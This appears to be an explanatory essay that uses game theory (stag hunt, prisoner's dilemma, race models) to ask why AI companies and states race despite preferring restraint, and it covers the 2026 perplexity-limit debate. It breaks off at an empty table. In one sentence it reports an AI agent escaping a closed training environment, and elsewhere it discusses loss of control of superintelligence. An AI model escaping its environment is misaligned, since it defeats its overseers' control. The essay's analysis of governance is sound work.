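# Coordination failure in AI governance: why rivals who distrust each other can miss an agreement they would all prefer

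## What is a coordination failure, and where does it arise in AI governance?

A coordination failure is an outcome in which every party does worse than it would under another outcome they could reach by acting together. A bank run is one example. If all depositors leave their money in the bank, they all keep their savings. But a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first, and when enough depositors do this, the bank fails and many lose money.

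AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and agreements that steer how companies and states develop and use artificial intelligence, may suffer from the same kind of failure. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. When Amodei repeated the call in September, his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts. Yet later that month OpenAI presented products that would make AI more capable and more independent, as Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories of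 the July letter blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any single company from slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports.

### Parties, payoffs and trust

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide, makes that explanation precise. A party is anyone with a decision to make, here a company or a state. Each party can either race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or hold back, which means developing it more slowly or more carefully for the sake of safety. A payoff is a number for how good a party considers an outcome, given everything it cares about, including profit, security, prestige and the chance of a disaster.

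An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because whoever left would drink alone. Roussel and colleagues caution that knowing the two equilibria does not let either friend predict where the other will go, a limit that matters a good deal for AI.

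Trust, in the narrow sense used here, is a party's estimate of the probability that the others will hold back. A company with a trust of 0.9 thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival will hold back. A company may detest a rival and still trust it in this sense, perhaps because outside inspectors work in the rival's offices. The psychologist Robyn Dawes used the word in much the same way in 1980. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reports that Dawes reviewed experiments and concluded that people cooperate more readily when they understand the problem and have reason to believe that others will not defect.

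### Two tables that differ by one number

Take two parties, A and B, who choose once and at the same time, neither seeing what the other does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate each outcome. If both parties hold back, each gets 4, because both enjoy the benefits of AI at low risk. A party that races alone gets only 3, because it gains a lead but raises the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, including itself. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat loss of control over a very advanced AI as harming both the developer and its rival. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and the risk is high. A party that holds back while the other races gets 0, because it falls behind and still faces the danger.

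Companies that stop have reason to worry about falling behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and later wrote that it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei (2026) is more hopeful about acting first, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices attract recruits and that rival companies then copy them. If so, the payoff for holding back alone would be somewhat above 0. But this is one chief executive's account of his own company, and a safety practice that impresses job candidates may require giving up far less than months of progress.

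The game has two equilibria, one where both parties hold back and one where both race, and both parties prefer the first. If both are holding back, a party that switches to racing sees its payoff drop from 4 to 3. If both are racing, a party that switches to holding back drops from 2 to 0. When one holds back and the other races, either would gain by switching alone. The one holding back would get 2 instead of 0, and the one racing would get 4 instead of 3.

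A may know that B would also prefer both of them to hold back, but A still needs to know what B will do. That depends on what B expects of A, which depends in turn on what B thinks A expects of B. A holds back if its trust is 1 and races if its trust is 0, and racing then confirms B's own doubts. At some level of trust in between, the two choices are equally good. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to armaments and argued that states can keep threatening one another even when all of them prefer peace.

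The payoff for racing alone could rise from 3 to 5, while the other payoffs stay the same, if the lead became more valuable or an accident seemed less likely.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (5 rather than 4). If B races, A also does better by racing (2 rather than 0). B faces the same payoffs, so "both hold back" is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium left is "both race", although both parties would still prefer 4 to 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear weapons as an example. A weapon costs 1 to build, and a country that gets one before its rival can take 2 from that rival. If only one country arms, it therefore gains 1 and its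 rival loses 2. If neither arms, each gets 0, and if both arm, each loses 1. Both arm, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

The two tables differ in whether a party does better by racing alone or by holding back together with its rival. In the first table, holding back together is better, so trust can lead both parties to the good outcome. In the second, even a party that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, so trust is not enough, at least in a single round. Some economists use the term "coordination failure" only for games with more than one equilibrium, like the one in the first table. Dasdan uses it for any case in which individually rational choices produce collective harm, and calls the prisoner's dilemma the canonical example. The broader definition is more useful for AI because researchers still dispute which table applies.

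Real cases also have more than two parties. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety pact that President Trump brokered in September 2026. Adding parties can make the problem worse. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that if the gain from defecting and the total harm it causes both stay fixed, each of N parties bears only about one Nth of the harm it does. Dasdan concludes that the incentive to defect is stronger in a larger group, because each party benefits less from its own restraint.

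### Companies and states

The problem arises both between companies and between states. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, compete for customers, investors and staff. States, above all the United States and China, compete for security and economic power. According to Axios, a company or country that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

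Each level affects the other. American developers and policymakers fear that China would take the lead in AI if only the US slowed down, and this fear lowers the value of an agreement between two American companies. Suppose A and B are those companies, and a Chinese developer races whatever they do. If A and B both hold back, they lose ground to that developer, and much of the danger they hoped to avoid remains. Say their payoff for holding back together falls from 4 to 1 while the other numbers in the first table stay the same. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer racing together (2) to holding back together (1). They would race even if they trusted each other completely. Amodei reasons similarly when he rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

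Companies also influence governments, because governments and their advisers judge a foreign country's intentions largely by what its companies do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that a one-sided ban would give China an enormous advantage. According to Roussel and colleagues, the think tank's evidence was that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

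*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordination at both levels. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with one another, with government support because the law makes some forms of coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order, which helps if distrust between states is what keeps the companies racing.

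### The joint solutions proposed by late 2026

The proposals range from shared tests to an outright ban. Common safety tests ask the least of the parties. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and a shared way to report incidents, and the White House Accord asks its signatories for "four layers of controls and auditing". A limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, would go further. Amodei's November essay calls for laws that set a speed limit to keep this process from running in full. Pacing would slow the advance of AI capabilities in general so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a version in which companies would agree on limits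 to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. The most demanding proposal is a moratorium on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's statement would prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by November 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

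### Three ways a joint solution can fail

Sometimes the parties do not want an agreement. Game theorists call this deadlock when each party does better by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer racing together to holding back together. Deadlock is not a coordination failure, because there is no outcome both would prefer. The two American companies with a Chinese rival were in that position. A party may also prefer racing because it thinks the risks are small or the benefits of fast progress are large. Whether a party wants an agreement also depends on what is proposed. Amodei wants pacing but considers a pause undesirable, so a moratorium could fail for lack of support among people who would gladly sign something milder.

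Sometimes the parties want a joint solution but favour different versions of it, like the friends with their coffee shops. They may all prefer any version to none, yet still end up with none because each holds out for its favourite. The White House Accord exposed a similar disagreement. Basu reports that Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. OpenAI's proposal could lead to similar disputes. It suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure, but Constantin points out that it does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Each company will also prefer a measure that constrains its rivals more than itself.

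Sometimes the parties want the same solution but do not trust each other to keep to it. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which two states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races on to a risky victory.

The three cases look alike from outside because everybody races in all of them. Public statements do little to distinguish them, because a party with no wish to slow down risks nothing by claiming that it would if its rivals did. An observer would learn more from how a party responds to proof that its rival is holding back. A party with the payoffs of the first table would hold back too. A party in deadlock would keep racing, but so would a party in a prisoner's dilemma. It sincerely prefers joint restraint to a joint race, but racing while its rival holds back gives it 5 instead of 4. An offer of an enforceable agreement that binds both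 sides to fixed terms would distinguish these two. The party in the prisoner's dilemma would sign, because joint restraint gives it 4 and a joint race gives it 2, while the party in deadlock would refuse.

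## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a problem of trust or a dispute over terms?

The answer depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured. Filling in the table means guessing what a lead in AI is worth, how likely developers are to lose control of an advanced system, and how bad that would be. In the running example, raising a single payoff from 3 to 5 turned a game that trust can solve into one that it can't. Models of the AI race reach opposite conclusions for much the same reason, because they use different values for winning and for losing control.

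### Why teams cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

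A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. Enmity runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety level to 0.8 while the other stays at 1, it wins 68% of the time and expects 0.68 times 0.8, or about 0.54. Each team therefore has a reason to cut its precautions a little, and to cut them further once the other has done the same, until both reach a safety level of 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of all wins now end in disaster, so each expects only 0.25. Neither can gain by restoring its precautions alone, because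 it would then seldom win. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of between two options.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further cut no longer exceeds the loss. If a team with safety level s lowers it by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens in one case out of n if there are n teams. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

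Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
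| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, although when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower it by making a weak, reckless team less likely to win. More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, a small lead over the runner-up pushes the leading team to cut its precautions to stay in front. A team that does not know where anyone stands cannot react to the size of the gap. In 2013 ignorance was a fair assumption, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Frontier developers now compare their models on public tests every few weeks, so the columns on the right come closer to their situation.

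The table also includes a case with no dilemma, in which two moderately hostile teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities take full precautions and the risk is zero. The model also limits how bad a disaster can be. At an enmity of 1, a catastrophe that ruins everybody is no worse for a team than a rival's safe success. A team that considers catastrophe much worse than coming second has less reason to cut corners on safety, and the argument that the race is a problem of trust starts from this point.

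### Which payoffs make trust useful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe this race to the bottom among companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five factors that make a company more likely to hold back. All five are in the running example, one as trust and the other four as the payoffs in the table.

| Factor | What it refers to | A's value in the first table | Holding back is more attractive if it is |
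|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A's estimate of the probability that B holds back | varies | higher |
| Shared upside | Payoff when both hold back | 4 | higher |
| Low exposure | Payoff for holding back alone | 0 | higher |
| Low advantage | Payoff for racing alone | 3 | lower |
| Shared downside | Payoff when both race | 2 | lower |

If the four payoffs, from top to bottom, are a, b, c and d, and A's trust is p, then holding back is the better choice when p × (a − c) + (1 − p) × (b − d) is greater than zero. In the first table, a − c is 1 and b − d is −2, so enough trust makes the sum positive. The trust threshold, the level at which this happens, depends on all four payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a − c is −1, so both differences are negative and no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice. A reformer who wants to turn a dilemma into a problem of trust must therefore raise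 the payoff from joint restraint or lower the payoff from racing alone. Reducing the loss to a company that holds back alone helps, but it does not remove the temptation to race against a rival who is holding back.

Companies in other industries also gain from reaching the market first, yet drug makers do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. Liability for harm, for instance, lowers a firm's payoff from racing, whether or not its rivals race too. They doubt these pressures are strong enough in AI. Neither customers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product.

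Their analysis assumes that whoever moves first gains at least a moderate advantage, but they point out that latecomers often do better by learning from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is true, a company gains little by racing alone, and the dilemma disappears. Companies that hold back on safety grounds can also still compete on everything else. They conclude that an AI race *may* be a collective action problem, and they leave open how serious a one.

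### Why racing for superintelligence may not pay

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and reject the prisoner's dilemma outright for one case, a race between states to build superintelligence. They start from what supporters of an American race already believe: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They then ask what a race would look like if these beliefs were true.

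A race to build superintelligence would be likely to start a war, because a system that could defeat any army could also disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The race would also carry a serious risk of losing control of the system, because only a very sudden jump in ability would give one state a decisive lead, and such a jump would leave little time to work out how to control the result. Even a controlled system would give the few people who ran it enormous power, which they could use against their own government, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

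If racing is that dangerous, a state does best to hold back as long as its rival does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this "trust dilemma" with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter, so the argument works only with the order given here.) Joint restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome that even a suspicious state should try it.

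Their own example shows how rivals can still miss the good outcome. Suppose the US believes that if it races, it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its survival will then race, since 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back, even though the technology was the same.

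The argument is strong against the people it addresses, because they cannot easily reject it without giving up their own reasons for racing. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large gains short of military dominance, since that person has less to fear from a rival's pre-emptive attack and may still want to be ahead. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, partly because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. The payoffs they assume also fit states better than companies, because a company does not expect a military strike if it releases a model without further testing.

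### One model, four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues fit both views into one model by allowing a disaster to be worse than anything a rival could do. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities decide what happens:

- The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead, starting from 0 for states that are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely.
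- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states alike. If C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how far luck can overturn a lead.

The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 15% if it raced and zero if it paused. But racing also makes a state faster. If the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

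With those numbers, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.5 if it pauses too. If it races instead, it gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), which is lower than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. By the same kind of calculation, a state whose rival races does better to pause only if C is above about 8.9. The threshold is higher because a state that pauses alone wins only 18% of the time and its rival still exposes it to most of the risk. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, and the game is a problem of trust.

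These limits change when one state is ahead. The following ranges for C come from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time with a gap of 0.1 and 88% of the time with a gap of 0.2.

| Capability gap | Both race | Trust decides | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
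| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

So the same rules can produce a race that trust cannot prevent, a problem of trust, or a joint pause that needs no trust. In another outcome, which the symmetrical tables of the running example cannot show, a frontrunner with a comfortable lead pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard takes the risk because it has little other hope of winning. Better relations would not help much here, because the frontrunner may be right about what the laggard will do.

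Roussel and colleagues write that the unavoidable race is mainly a danger when the states are nearly level, but this doesn't quite match their formulas. When one state has a small lead, C has to reach 2.8 before a joint pause is stable, compared with 1.6 at parity, because the state that is behind gains more from speed than a level rival would. Parity instead produces the widest range in which the outcome depends on trust.

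A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W is 0.7, level states can sustain a joint pause once C is above 0.8. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier. If σ is 0.2 and W is back at 1, the threshold for C is again about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formulas leave out the possibility that nobody can build it, because somebody always wins.

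### How much the assumptions matter

The 15% risk is the least well-supported number in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys. In one, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. An answer of "at least 10%" does not establish a figure of 15%, and the researchers were not estimating how much risk a race would add to careful development. If the risk is 5%, level states need a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a joint pause is stable. The same four outcomes remain possible, but two governments that accept the model could still conclude that they face different ones because they trust different surveys.

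Modelling the race with only two players probably makes restraint look more likely than it is. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which pausing makes sense. They cite Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model the risk rises from 50% to 80% when there are five bitter rivals instead of two. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by pointing out that computing power and talent are concentrated in very few places. That is reasonable for the US and China, but several American companies are close enough to the frontier to race each other.

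The choice between racing and pausing leaves out pacing, the middle option that most companies are discussing. Roussel and colleagues list such an option as a possible extension and guess that it would be rational only under very specific conditions. Armstrong and colleagues' sliding scale suggests that a middle option gives cautious parties something milder than a halt to agree on, but also lets everyone cheat by small amounts.

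The model also treats each state as a single actor that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American leaders face elections every four years and that a loser might carry on with its own dangerous project after the race. They also treat C as known, although a government can act only on what it believes. They see grounds for optimism here. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain that autumn, and President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results. These events show that concern spread quickly, but not that it outweighs the wish to win, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

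### When a party would rather see everyone race

In the model, no state ever prefers a joint race to a joint pause, however one sets the numbers, because racing together leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged and adds a 15% risk of disaster. The model's construction therefore rules out the deadlock described earlier, in which there is no joint solution to miss.

This follows from an odd feature of the model, in which a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win. Such a pause amounts to very careful development. Under an actual moratorium, nobody would win while it lasted. Suppose a moratorium is worth 0.5 to each state, a number invented for illustration, and that the frontrunner has a gap of 0.2, with W and C both at 1. The frontrunner then expects about 0.60 from a joint race, and the laggard about −0.05. The laggard would sign a moratorium, but the frontrunner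 would refuse because it expects more from racing.

Both states may refuse a halt if the benefits of AI spread widely. If the states are level and W is only 0.3, the loser of the race still gets 0.7 as long as there is no disaster. Each state then expects 0.57 from a joint race and 0.5 from a halt. Both prefer to race, so distrust is not what prevents a halt. People who think that AI will soon cure diseases, and that a disaster is unlikely, may see the race this way. If they are wrong about the risk, the result could be catastrophic, but better coordination would not correct their estimates.

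A refusal is easier to overcome when only one state refuses. In the example with the confident frontrunner, the two states together get 1.0 from a halt and 0.55 from a race, so the laggard could give the frontrunner 0.2 in some other form, perhaps trade concessions, and both would still be better off than if they raced. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that if holding back creates more value in total, parties who can redistribute that value may be able to negotiate restraint. But they would then have to bargain over the terms, and that bargaining can also fail.

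### When everyone wants a deal but not the same deal

The friends with their two coffee shops faced the mildest form of this difficulty. In the running example, suppose A and B have solved the problem of trust, perhaps because inspectors can catch any violation, and only have to choose between two versions of a limit. If they don't both sign the same version, each gets 2, the payoff for racing.

| | B signs A's version | B signs B's version |
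|---|---|---|
| A signs A's version | A gets 5, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| A signs B's version | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 5 |

Either agreement is better for both parties than none. Yet if A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will give way, A does better to insist on its own version than to accept a guaranteed payoff of 3. B can reason the same way, so both may keep racing while each waits for the other to concede.

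The political scientist Stephen Krasner described this problem in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of how states settled rules for broadcasting, telecommunications, satellite observation and the radio spectrum. Almost any division of the radio spectrum is better than having stations drown each other out, but states disagreed about which division to adopt. Krasner found that power did more to settle such disputes than better information or monitoring. A powerful state could influence who took part in the negotiations, act first and leave others to adapt, or use threats and rewards in other areas to make refusal less attractive. On this view, an AI agreement is likely to reflect the wishes of the party that could best manage without one.

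James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), argued that states usually face both problems, first agreeing on terms and then making sure that everyone keeps to them. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to keep because a cheat has more to lose, but it is harder to reach because the terms will matter for longer. Suppose the payoffs in the table above are yearly. If A accepts B's version of a ten-year deal at once, it gets 30. If A holds out for a year, it gets 47 if B then gives in and 29 if A does. A risks 1 to gain 17, so a 6% chance of success is enough to justify the wait. For a two-year deal, A risks 1 to gain 1 and needs a 50% chance. Negotiators who expect the first AI limits to shape the industry for decades therefore have good reason to hold out for the terms they want. But if another year of racing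 could bring an accident, they also have a reason to settle sooner.

### Would a slowdown freeze the leaders' advantage?

Parties that are behind can object that a slowdown locks in the existing order. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this objection. With a gap of 0.2, a joint pause leaves the frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning and the laggard with 12%, the same odds as before. If the winner takes everything, the pause is a much better deal for the frontrunner than for the laggard, even though both prefer it to a joint race.

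The strength of the objection depends on the kind of limit. A speed limit that lets every developer improve by the same amount each year would preserve the gap between them. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up until they reach it too. Leaders should therefore prefer speed limits and laggards should prefer ceilings, and both can defend their preference on safety grounds. A ceiling stops the most dangerous system from becoming more dangerous, but it also leaves several developers with similar capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is when the leader has the most reason to cut its precautions once the limit is lifted.

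A party that does not want any limit may also use fairness as an excuse. Offering a ceiling that lets a laggard catch up would help to distinguish this excuse from a sincere objection, because a laggard worried about being kept behind should welcome the offer.

### The argument over perplexity

The dispute over how to measure a limit became concrete in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers measure it on unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specified milestone. OpenAI's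 chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the measure in a proposal published on 30 November. They presented the limits as compatible with competition, which they said drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results for 13 models and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

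Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but objected to perplexity as the basis for a limit. The score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for good results and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Developers who could not lower their perplexity would put more effort into that later stage, which has safety problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to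 find better training methods.

Outside analysts were also lukewarm. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing. They note that Pachocki himself had listed several weaknesses, including that companies are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its own code, so a rival's score on different text would not be comparable. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the score. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but bad at predicting ordinary text.

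Self-interest could explain part of the companies' disagreement over what to measure, since a perplexity limit would constrain a company strong in pretraining more than one strong in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's own score was improving unusually fast when it proposed the limit, so a strict one would soon have constrained OpenAI itself. A neutral engineer could also raise Kaplan's objections, and Pachocki had already conceded part of them. The companies also differ somewhat in what they want to prevent. OpenAI wants to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, while Kaplan's stated concern is recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so the same measure may not suit both purposes.

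Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger system, so a combined measure is an obvious compromise. The level of the limit will be harder to settle. A company just below the proposed limit and a company far below it can agree on how to measure perplexity and still want different limits. The disclosures that make a common limit possible also reveal to each company how close its rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge raised the risk of disaster for two bitter rivals from 50% to 67%.

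## How much distrust is enough to defeat a solution that everyone prefers?

In the running example, two parties who both prefer joint restraint will still race if each sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 4p from holding back, which gives it 4 if B also holds back and 0 otherwise. Racing gives A 3 if B holds back and 2 otherwise, so A expects 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which requires p to be at least 2/3. If p is 0.6, A expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so two parties with this much trust will both race even though each thinks the other will probably hold back.

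Compared with matching the rival's choice, a side loses 1 by racing when the rival holds back and 2 by holding back when the rival races. The trust threshold is the second loss divided by the sum of the two, or 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. If the payoff for holding back alone were 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2. Cutting the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2 would have the same effect.

Robert Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the main obstacle to cooperation between rivals. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to leave the stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. An AI start-up with a few months of money left is in a similar position, while a large company with other income can more easily survive being wrong about a rival.

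Other payoffs give very different thresholds. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and no other outcome is worth more than 2, the threshold is only 1/9, or about 11%, so a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the threshold depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be. For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, their formulas give a threshold of 79% if a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, 48% if it is three times as bad and 20% if it is five times as bad. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore make up for a lack of trust, as long as both sides accept it.

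### Why racing is the safer choice

The example has two equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium does not determine which one rational parties will reach. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test called risk dominance. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains that, for two parties, the test multiplies what each would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium, then compares the products. If both hold back, either would lose 1 by switching alone, so the product is 1. If both race, either would lose 2, so the product is 4. The joint race has the larger product and is therefore risk-dominant. In a symmetrical game, a quicker calculation gives the same answer. A party with no idea what its rival will do might put the chance of restraint at 50%, and would then expect a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing.

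Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to explain why the better equilibrium is not always the obvious one. A person who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both gain if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone who is at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

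Still, risk dominance measures how exposed a party is, not what it will do. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave priority to a different rule, under which players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone. By that rule, A and B should hold back. Van Damme and Carlsson object that the usual arguments for the rule come close to assuming that the players are rational as a group, which is what is in doubt. They also point out that people in experiments often miss the better equilibrium.

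### Why more parties need more trust

Suppose restraint works only if everybody holds back, and a single racer leaves those who held back with 0. With N parties, A then needs a two-thirds chance that all N − 1 others will hold back. If the others decide independently and A trusts them equally, that chance is the probability that any one of them holds back, raised to the power N − 1. With five parties, A must be about 90% confident that each of the other four will hold back, since four chances of 90% combine to about 66%.

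The requirement is lower if the arrangement still holds when one party races. The right-hand column below shows the case where A's payoffs are the same as before as long as at most one of the others races.

| Number of parties | Trust needed in each, if one racer spoils the result | Trust needed in each, if the result survives one racer |
|---|---|---|
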